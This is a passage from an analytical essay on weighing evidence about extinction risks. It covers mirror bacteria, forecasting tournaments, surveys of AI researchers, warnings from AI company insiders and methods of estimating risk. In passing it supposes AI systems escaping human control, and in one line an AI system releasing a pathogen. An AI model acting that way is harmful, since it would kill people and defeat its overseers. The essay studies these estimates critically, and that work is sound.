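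Immunologists raise a different objection, that ordinary germs use specialised molecules to attach to and damage their hosts, and reversed versions would not fit. A sceptical speaker concluded in slides presented to the National Academies that a mirror germ "would not likely be an effective pathogen". Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, concede that those molecules would probably fail, but argue that a bacterium could kill simply by multiplying inside a body that did not resist it. They compare this to rare inherited disorders that disable part of the immune system. These disorders cause severe infections from early life and kill 40% or more of patients despite treatment.

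Cooper and Sweere admit that the comparison is imperfect because it leaves out immune defences that don't depend on handedness. If the defences work independently, the ones that still function could partly make up for the rest, but if each depends on the one before, a single failure could disable them all. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for mirror bacteria. Cooper is also an author of the 2024 warning, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity set up to address the risk, so their admissions about these gaps deserve more weight than the claims they make with confidence.

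Researchers can study how a drug might affect mirror bacteria without having any, by testing the drug's mirror image on ordinary bacteria. The two experiments are reflections of each other, so they should give the same result. Kleinman and colleagues, in *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, tested mirror versions of four approved antibiotics on ordinary bacteria and found that they had little or no effect. They concluded that the approved drugs would probably fail against mirror bacteria. One reviewer called this a reasonable substitute for a direct test but still an inference, and noted that some other mirror-image compounds do kill ordinary bacteria. Another thought the paper's opening claims about a pandemic were overstated.

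Both criticisms are fair. The reflection is exact for a drug and a microbe in a dish, but a patient's body is not reversed, so the result can't show how an infection would develop. Cooper and Sweere expect a few existing antibiotics to keep working because their molecules have no handedness, though they doubt that drugs alone would cure a patient whose immune system did not respond. They also suggest testing how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror-image nutrients. The modellers' case would be stronger if the bacteria starved, and the warning would be stronger if they adapted quickly.

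### Agreement, and where it stops

Institutions responded quickly. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers endorsed a statement against creating mirror life. Think Global Health reports that, as far as its contributors know, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria has stopped. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that in 2026 UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium and, in July, the United States banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms. No binding global ban exists, and many of the restrictions don't cover privately funded work.

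The wording of warnings about mirror bacteria has grown stronger. In 2024 the scientists could not rule out the worst case. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high". They may have been describing the severity of the outcome rather than its probability, but a reader could easily mistake the phrase for a new finding. CERN's assurances about the safety of its collider grew stronger in much the same way. The Straits Times article, which favours a ban, still describes many of the risks as extrapolations that nobody could confirm without making the organism.

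Not everyone is convinced. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that as a threat to the human race mirror life is "about position 382 on my list", though he wants more study. Esvelt complains that nobody has made a meaningful attempt to refute the hypothesis. If he is right, that weakens the evidence as well as counting in his favour, because an argument that few capable opponents have attacked may contain flaws that nobody has looked for. Nuclear winter has faced much tougher scrutiny from rival laboratories, which have tried to refute it with their own computer models. The claim that survives is more precise about where it could be wrong.

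The changes of mind are still evidence that the argument is good, because people seldom give up a cherished project for a bad one. Adamala and Glass had careers and grants that gave them reason to reject the argument, and Glass said he started feeling ill as he realised what his own work might lead to. But anyone who listened and remained unconvinced had no reason to sign the article, and nobody has published how many such people there were. Those who changed their minds were also persuaded mostly by existing knowledge from separate fields, such as how immune cells detect bacteria, rather than by a new experiment.

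Schneider revised his view of nuclear winter because of better models, and Sagan revised his after the Kuwaiti fires, but Robock's and Reisner's groups still disagree, and governments have done little. defensehub's *Reevaluating the Unthinkable* says that scientific uncertainty gave policymakers a convenient reason to dismiss the subject, and that the proposed remedy, total nuclear disarmament, was impractical. Funders acted on mirror bacteria within two years, despite having less observational evidence, mainly because they had to give up only something that did not exist yet.

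Specialists agree less about precautions that would block useful research. Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, reversed copies of the structures that make proteins in cells, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living organism would then be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop them because they might produce new medicines more efficiently, and he says mirror organisms are far beyond present science. To choose between these positions, a regulator would need to know how much closer a mirror ribosome would bring researchers to making a mirror bacterium, which is a narrower question than whether mirror life could kill everyone.

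## What expert judgement can show

The synthetic biologists who took up mirror bacteria in 2019 knew how to build cells, but none of them specialised in how bodies fight infection. Expertise on AI is divided in a similar way. To judge whether AI could kill everyone, someone would need to understand how AI systems are likely to develop, how they might kill people or take power from them, and how to turn patchy evidence into a probability. Evan Hubinger knows a lot about how AI systems develop. Virologists know more about whether a plague would reach every island, and electrical engineers know more about how long a power grid would run unattended. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on short-term questions, are good at estimating probabilities but may never have trained a model or grown a virus.

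Nobody has had practice at the whole task of forecasting human extinction. A doctor who misdiagnoses a patient often finds out within weeks and can learn from the mistake, but someone who puts the probability of extinction at 10% gets no such correction.

### A tournament on human extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose organisers included Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged the teams, so that each side had to answer the other before everyone revised their forecasts.

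Because the organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and predicted the other participants' forecasts well. Rewarding the second skill is called reciprocal scoring, and it worked as well as ordinary scoring in tests on the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor object in AI as Normal Technology that it works only if extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. The institute has now published the median forecasts, so anyone in a repeat of the tournament could start from those.

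The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results, and the table adds figures for AI and engineered diseases. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left.

| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
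| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 1% (biological risk experts) | 0.01% |

AI experts and superforecasters disagree about extinction risk from AI by enough to change a decision. In the invented example, a worldwide halt to AI development was worthwhile if the probability of extinction was above about 0.5%. The AI experts' median estimate is well above that threshold, and the superforecasters' is a little below it.

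Members of each group also disagreed widely. A quarter of the AI experts put extinction by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median. Saying that "AI experts think the risk is 3%" therefore gives only the median of a wide range of estimates.

### Why few minds changed

Four months of argument hardly moved either side. The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as Bayesian reasoning requires. They think participants were looking for support for what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on questions where no result would ever come in to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but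 not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The contrast between near and distant forecasts is weak evidence of bias. A person who expects dangerous AI to arrive in 2060 should make unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease, which is stronger evidence. Knowing about neural networks is no reason to think nuclear war is deadlier, so part of each estimate probably came from a general view of how fragile humanity is.

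The format may also have contributed. Participants argued in written comments spread over 59 questions, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, could not recall ever changing their mind in that kind of exchange.

The institute therefore tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20. The groups disagreed much less about the harm AI might do in the longer run. Much of their dispute was about how soon things could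 go badly wrong, which depends on general beliefs about how quickly the world changes.

### Which side the first results favour

The tournament's participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions, the first whose answers became known.

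The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which they did. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. On each measure, the experts' probability for the actual outcome was between 2 and 4 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but the evidence is far weaker than that because the four results share a cause, the rapid improvement of AI models.

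The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both were no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy much more than belonging to either group did.

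The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress undermines their low estimate of extinction only as far as that estimate relied on slow progress. When the organisers asked them to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction by AI more than quadrupled, to about 1%. Anyone who trusts the superforecasters on everything except the speed of AI should therefore use a figure nearer 1% than 0.38%, and that change crosses the threshold for the halt.

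The most accurate participants disagreed about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about any of the long-term risks, so the accuracy scores are little help in deciding whom to believe.

### What a track record can't reveal

Narayanan and Kapoor think that no record of past forecasts could settle the matter. They argue that predicting elections well does not make someone an authority on whether aliens will land next year, and that extinction by AI is just as unlike anything forecasters have practised on. They also make a mathematical argument about rare events.

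Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, judge long lists of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of ten thousand. F is the better forecaster, but their scores will be almost the same.

One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Only one event in 100 has a true probability below 1%, and for those events G's excess adds at most 0.01², or 0.0001, to her expected score. Her average disadvantage over the whole list is less than a millionth of a point, while the effect of luck on the score for a single event is hundreds of thousands of times larger. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that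 it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G. The logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more severely, reduces this to about a hundred million. If G's minimum forecast is ε, the number needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score and 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score.

Contrary to their conclusion, a judge could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks. The numbers are so large because the rare events are only a hundredth of the list, so the other scores outweigh theirs. A judge could look only at the events to which G gave a 1% chance. If 1% were right, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 300 independent events of this kind happened. If the true probabilities were one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. So 300 forecasts, with none of the events happening, would be enough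 to reject her 1% by the standard applied earlier to the nuclear record.

But G would have to make the same sort of error about those 300 events as she makes about AI, and nobody has a list of such events. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore rests mainly on their argument from dissimilarity, and the trillion forecasts support it less than they appear to.

Scoring rules also penalise the two kinds of error differently. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an uncertain forecaster will report the high end of her range. They say more precisely in a footnote that the rule rewards her for reporting the average. Reporting the average should not count as exaggeration, because it is the right number for deciding on a precaution, as with the person who thought the risk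 equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%.

In reply to the essay, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus argued that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words such as "negligible". The employee gives the example of a person who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a hugely disruptive cyberattack using AI, and would move to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total. The error supports the employee's argument, since nobody could have found it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

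The reply also notes that Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance in December 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They had raised this to 70% by 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. The example supports the use of forecasting for wars, where troops gathering at a border are a widely recognised warning sign. People who disagree about AI haven't agreed on what would count as a comparable sign.

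Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting AI milestones, as long as readers check the definitions. They accepted a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. They didn't think the forecast was much evidence about whether AI would replace workers, and still less about whether it would kill people.

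### Asking thousands of researchers

A survey reaches many more people than a tournament, but each person spends only a few minutes on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. One question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Either figure could appear in a headline as "what AI researchers think".

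The wording of the question affected the answers. Other respondents, chosen at random, answered a version that named "human inability to control" AI systems as the cause. Their median was 10%, twice as high, although the narrower outcome can't be more probable than the broader one. The forecasters in Istanbul showed the same pattern.

The form of the answer can matter far more. A separate survey of the public for the tournament showed some people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". They gave extinction a probability nearly a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that somebody who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a reasonable defence of the median, but it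 would be easy to test by asking AI researchers both forms of the question.

Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. Half of them put the risk at 5% or more, so strictly the survey shows only that at least 7.5% of the people contacted hold that view. Any conclusion about the rest assumes that they resemble those who answered. Grace gives some good reasons to think they do. The invitation referred to "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page. Respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

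People who had hardly considered the subject gave the same answer as everyone else. This largely answers the objection that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but it also makes the 5% less convincing as expert opinion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the arguments for concern, and the best replies, to a random half of a group that had read neither.

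*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey than Grace's. In 2024, the team asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that most worried them. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use and 9% who named misinformation. Another 4% of the answers concerned alignment and control, which the team counted separately. The team concludes that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology. But the 3% is only the share of researchers who put existential risk first. A homeowner who sees a 5% chance of a fire may still say that the mortgage worries her most. The survey need not contradict Grace's, because it doesn't show how many researchers consider existential risk likely enough to act on.

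O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate than Grace. They report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed 4,260 answers from 99,516 invitations, or about 4%. They also criticise Grace's survey for treating AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Grace's answer is more modest than the headlines about her work. She thinks the researchers' guesses show that some people who work in AI are worried, and that they justify a serious investigation but not a policy built on the exact numbers.

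The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% thought it not at all plausible. Even if the sample had been random, the 30% would have a margin of error of about nine points. A "major risk to humanity" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction.

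### Who becomes an expert

People choose their professions partly because of what they already believe. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many researchers go into AI because they think it will change the world, and that anyone who thinks so can easily imagine it changing the world for the worse. They say that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the smaller community that works on AI safety. In February 2026, 59 leading people in that community and in the wider study of existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject had a median of around 50% before the event began.

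Selection can also bias experts' estimates downwards, because people who think AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to build it. Those whose income depends on AI also have a motive for thinking it safe. So we can't correct the experts' figures just by lowering them.

About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members prioritise preventing extinction. The movement may have made those experts more worried, or their worries may have drawn them to it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters are also biased towards concern, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. But this is a much weaker reason to doubt the superforecasters' median forecast than the experts', because so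 few superforecasters had attended a meeting.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the whole field of existential risk studies. They argue that its most influential approach comes from a small group with unrepresentative values, who regard a future of very advanced technology as humanity's proper destination. They say these values affect which dangers the field studies and even what it counts as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from how bad that would be, make more use of established risk assessment methods, and bring in people with other backgrounds. They also want the public to have a say in the policies.

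A like-minded field can overlook dangers as well as exaggerate them, so the criticism that its members think alike doesn't show that their estimates are too high. But agreement among ten members is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers, because the members have often read the same books and seen one another's numbers. The tournament's organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%.

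### One in thirty

People can widely repeat a respected author's estimates without the reasons behind them. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the papers on natural extinction rates and on flawed safety arguments, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones.

Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, searches Ord's chapter for an argument that leads to 1 in 30 and finds none. Ord describes how cheap biotechnology is becoming, how often germs escape from laboratories, and how the Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons. He also cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed people with nerve gas and tried to weaponise anthrax. Thorstad replies that experts who consider the risk tiny also know all of this. He adds that Ord leaves out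 how little the Soviet scientists achieved, since one specialist judged that they never made a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad also denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, and says that in any case Ord needed evidence that such a group would have the means.

He is right that the chapter doesn't derive a number from these facts, which would fit 1 in 3,000 about as well as 1 in 30. One reader objected that biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it is today, and that nobody can have observations from then. That is a good reason not to treat the Soviet failure as proof of safety, but it doesn't help in choosing between the two numbers, because vaccines and protective equipment will improve as well.

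A detailed case may also be too dangerous to make public. The tournament's organisers worried about spreading dangerous ideas, so they kept extinction by pathogens out of the discussions and covered it only in surveys that didn't ask for reasons. Anyone who knew of a plausible way to kill everyone with a virus should keep quiet about it. The lack of a published argument is therefore weaker evidence against Ord than it would be on most subjects, but readers can't give much weight to an argument they haven't seen. A government could ask sceptical biologists with security clearance to examine the case and publish only their verdict.

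Thorstad also says that most experts are deeply sceptical of estimates like Ord's. Another reader thought this claim was poorly supported. Across the series, Thorstad's evidence came mainly from a group of researchers at King's College London, a panel that one of them convened, and a paper on do-it-yourself biology. He did not try to count how many experts agreed. He mentioned that the superforecasters lowered their estimate for biological extinction from 0.1% to 0.01% during the tournament, but not that the biological risk experts raised theirs from 0.7% to 1%.

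The XPT forecasting tournament can't settle how large the biological risk is. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 14 biological risk experts answered the first survey and only seven answered the last, so the rise in their estimates might reflect who dropped out. The organisers had also recruited some of these experts for their interest in existential risk. The experts' 1% estimate for extinction is closer to Ord's 3.3% than it looks, because Ord's figure covers about 20 more years and includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors.

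The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. Their estimate of the probability of extinction by an engineered pathogen was a hundred times the superforecasters', but they expected fewer attacks with biological weapons that would kill over 100,000 people by 2050. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimate to the specific ways extinction could happen, or that they had in mind a scenario the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. They may also have expected the danger to come after 2050. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts as its "gold standard" for biological catastrophes, while accepting that they may be wrong. Because the two groups' estimates differ a hundredfold, the choice of group can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

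### Warnings from inside the companies

Unlike outsiders, people who work at AI companies see models before release, know which safety tests the company skipped, and hear what managers say in private. After resigning, Jacob Coxon wrote that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If several colleagues confirmed this, it would be good evidence of what those executives believe, but weaker evidence that they are right.

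A resignation gets attention partly because it is costly. Coxon gave up a well-paid job, so he was probably not advertising his employer's products. But someone can be sincere and still misjudge the risk of extinction. Suppose 5,000 people work at the leading companies, and each year one in 1,000 would resign with a public warning even if the danger were negligible. We should then expect five such resignations a year, and one more would hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger. Fifty in a year would be much stronger evidence of danger, especially if they came from teams that did not work together.

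Agreement between insiders should also be discounted, because their views may not be independent. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano, Hubinger and Coxon have all worked in the same small industry, where people have discussed these arguments for years. It is still worth finding out what changed Christiano's mind, because "now" implies that something raised his estimate. If that was an observation, such as the behaviour of a new model, other researchers could examine it.

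Roger Boisjoly's warning about the space shuttle was easier to act on than any of these. He named the part that would fail and the conditions that made failure likely, and his managers had the records to check his claim. In the September dispute, the closest equivalent was Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, rather than his 10% estimate. He leads that work, so he would know whether a plan existed. Anthropic could also prove him wrong by publishing a plan, and outside researchers could then assess whether it would work.

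## Putting unequal evidence together

A minister who wants to know whether AI could kill everyone may have an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, a scenario, a history of past disasters and a survey of researchers. She can't average them, because they concern different steps of the claim. They also overlap, since the surveyed researchers had probably read about incidents and scenarios. How carefully she must combine them depends on what she will do with the result.

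### What the estimate is for

*Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) describes three uses for an estimate: weighing the cost of a precaution, ranking one risk against another, and helping different groups work together.

Weighing costs requires the most precision, but only when the estimated risk is near the threshold for acting. If halting AI development is worthwhile above a risk of 0.5%, a minister can make the same decision on estimates of 2% and 20%, but estimates of 0.3% and 0.7% support opposite decisions.

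Ranking risks doesn't require precise estimates of their probabilities. Even if Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics were a hundred times too high, the corrected figure of 1 in 3,000 would still be above his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural ones.

Groups that want to coordinate often need only a rough figure that all of them accept. Martin Hellman's 2008 estimate of the risk of nuclear war is an example. He counted three events in 50 years that might have set off a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, and assumed that one in three such events would do so. He put the chance that a crisis would lead somebody to use a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and gave the same range for the chance that full-scale war would follow. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. He left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 because he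 didn't want to seem alarmist. Omitting them was a sensible way to persuade doubters that the risk deserved a proper study, but it makes his figure a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on preventing a war.

People often take a number produced for one purpose and use it for another. Rowe and Beard say that one of the most widely cited estimates of long-term human extinction comes from the economist Nicholas Stern, who needed a discount rate for his review of climate policy. A discount rate makes future benefits count for less, and Stern used one because future people might never exist. He chose the highest rate he thought anyone could justify, so anyone who quotes it as a best guess about extinction is misusing it. Rowe and Beard want authors to state what each estimate is for.

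GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a summary of a 2020 paper by the risk analyst Seth Baum, argues that quantifying a risk matters only when the result affects a decision. Baum adds that officials often care less about the figure than about what they can learn from the analysis behind it.

### Ten methods and no winner

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten methods of estimating such risks. They asked how well each method uses the limited evidence (rigour) and deals with doubt (uncertainty), whether a small research group could apply it (accessibility), and whether its results help people choose policies (utility). The table gives their ratings for six of the ten methods.

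| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

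A Bayesian network is a diagram of how the parts of a system affect one another, with a probability for each link. An adapted scientific model might be a climate model that researchers rerun to look for catastrophic warming. Every method did badly on at least one criterion, and Baum noticed that the methods that give good results are hard to use. Ease of use matters to a researcher choosing a method, but a minister judging the result can ignore it.

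The ratings are themselves informal judgements. In 2018 Rowe and Beard rated extrapolation from past data high for rigour, but two years later they and Fox rated it low. Their rating of how well a single person's opinion handles uncertainty fell from high to very low, though they had also changed what that criterion meant. The table is reasonable for deciding which questions to ask about an estimate, but not how much weight to give it.

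A respectable method doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. Virologists and epidemiologists have argued about experiments that make dangerous flu viruses spread more easily. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus, about 0.2% for each year that a laboratory operates, by a 5% to 60% chance that the infection spreads around the world. This gives each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. Ron Fouchier, who does such experiments, used the same simple model but argued that the old accident records didn't reflect modern safety standards. According to Beard and colleagues, his answer differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million. The disagreement was about the inputs, so a reader deciding which estimate to trust has to examine the accident records and the safety equipment.

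Beard and colleagues also found that researchers keep repeating weak estimates when better ones exist. For example, one figure for the frequency of supervolcanic eruptions is popular among existential risk researchers, although volcanologists often consider it too pessimistic. Many authors didn't explain their reasoning or state how unsure they were, even though doing so would have taken little extra work. Beard and colleagues attribute this to concern for reputation, since an author who admits doubt seems less credible and one who shows the reasoning may turn out to be wrong. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, a reply to Baum, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept that rigour and ease of use conflict but say that the field could easily improve on both.

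They mainly recommend structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for questioning experts that is designed to reduce bias. They think it would be especially valuable for AI, because every source on AI in their review relied at least partly on opinion. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, a panel of experts answers the same questions in two or more rounds. After each round, an organiser circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Anyone with an extreme answer has to justify it, and all the experts may then revise their answers. In a newer procedure called IDEA, the experts argue openly, aren't pushed towards consensus, and give their final estimates in private.

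Careful questioning can turn a flat denial into a reason that readers can examine. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease whether a natural disease could ever kill a billion people, and they doubted it. He asked for a fundamental reason why not, and then what properties such a disease would need. By the end only one of them still called it impossible, now on the grounds that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. But an interviewer who pushes in one direction may get the answer he expects, so the specialists who came to think it possible should have faced equally hard questions about why.

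Structured methods for gathering expert judgment don't produce agreement where the evidence is thin. A Delphi study of hepatitis C in Egypt failed to reach a consensus on how quickly the disease progresses, although doctors see patients with it every day. The tournament described in the previous section used many of the same techniques, and few participants changed their minds. The experts' written reasons are probably more useful to a minister than the final median, because they show her which fact the experts disagree about.

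### One number, a range or two numbers

A single probability is easy to use in a calculation, but it doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Rowe and Beard recommend adding a separate rating for confidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. In 2013 the IPCC wrote that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years, with "medium confidence". "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, while "medium confidence" describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. A report could likewise give both an asteroid impact and an AI takeover a low probability, with high confidence in the asteroid estimate and low confidence in the takeover estimate.

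Ranges convey more than single numbers, but people misread them. Anthony Barrett and colleagues were 90% confident that the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lies between 0.001% and 7% a year. Some readers take the middle of such a range as a prediction. Others conclude that nothing is known about the risk and ignore it. Rowe and Beard reply that an upper end of 7% is a reason to pay more attention, which is right unless other evidence lowers that figure. In this case, the decades since 1945 without a nuclear attack are hard to reconcile with a long-run average as high as 7%, though that figure might still be right for a year with a serious crisis.

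In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes reporting two numbers, belief and plausibility. The terms come from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

He explains them with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star among six sides, so your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Two sides certainly have no star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three hidden sides and would close if you looked at them.

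Lohn writes an assessment as three numbers that add up to one: the certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), the certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calculates probability from the first two alone:

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Suppose an expert says there is a 25% chance that AI will cause human extinction. She might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], because 0.25 ÷ 1 is 0.25. In that case she thinks she has all the relevant evidence and that three quarters of it points to survival, so her Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. Or she might mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], because 0.001 ÷ 0.004 is also 0.25. Then she has almost no evidence either way, and her Belief is 0.001 and her Plausibility is 0.997. A minister should respond differently in the second case, where paying for research makes much more sense because nearly everything that could settle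 the matter is still unknown.

The same approach can show what two people disagree about. Lohn uses the worried and sceptical groups from the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, whose estimates he gives as 25% and 0.1%. The worried group might hold [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the evidence for survival is. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups, because their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe. His point is that nobody asked them how strong they thought the evidence was on each side.

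He admits that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify what nobody knows, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. He advises officials to keep asking experts for a probability, and also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and against it.

### Two witnesses who can't both be right

Evidence theory also has rules for combining sources that conflict. Lohn's example is a murder with one killer. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, while Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. An unreliable witness gives no information either way. If the witnesses' reliability is independent, there are four cases.

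| Mrs Peacock | Miss Scarlett | Product | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 | Mustard did it |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 | Plum did it |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 | Nothing |
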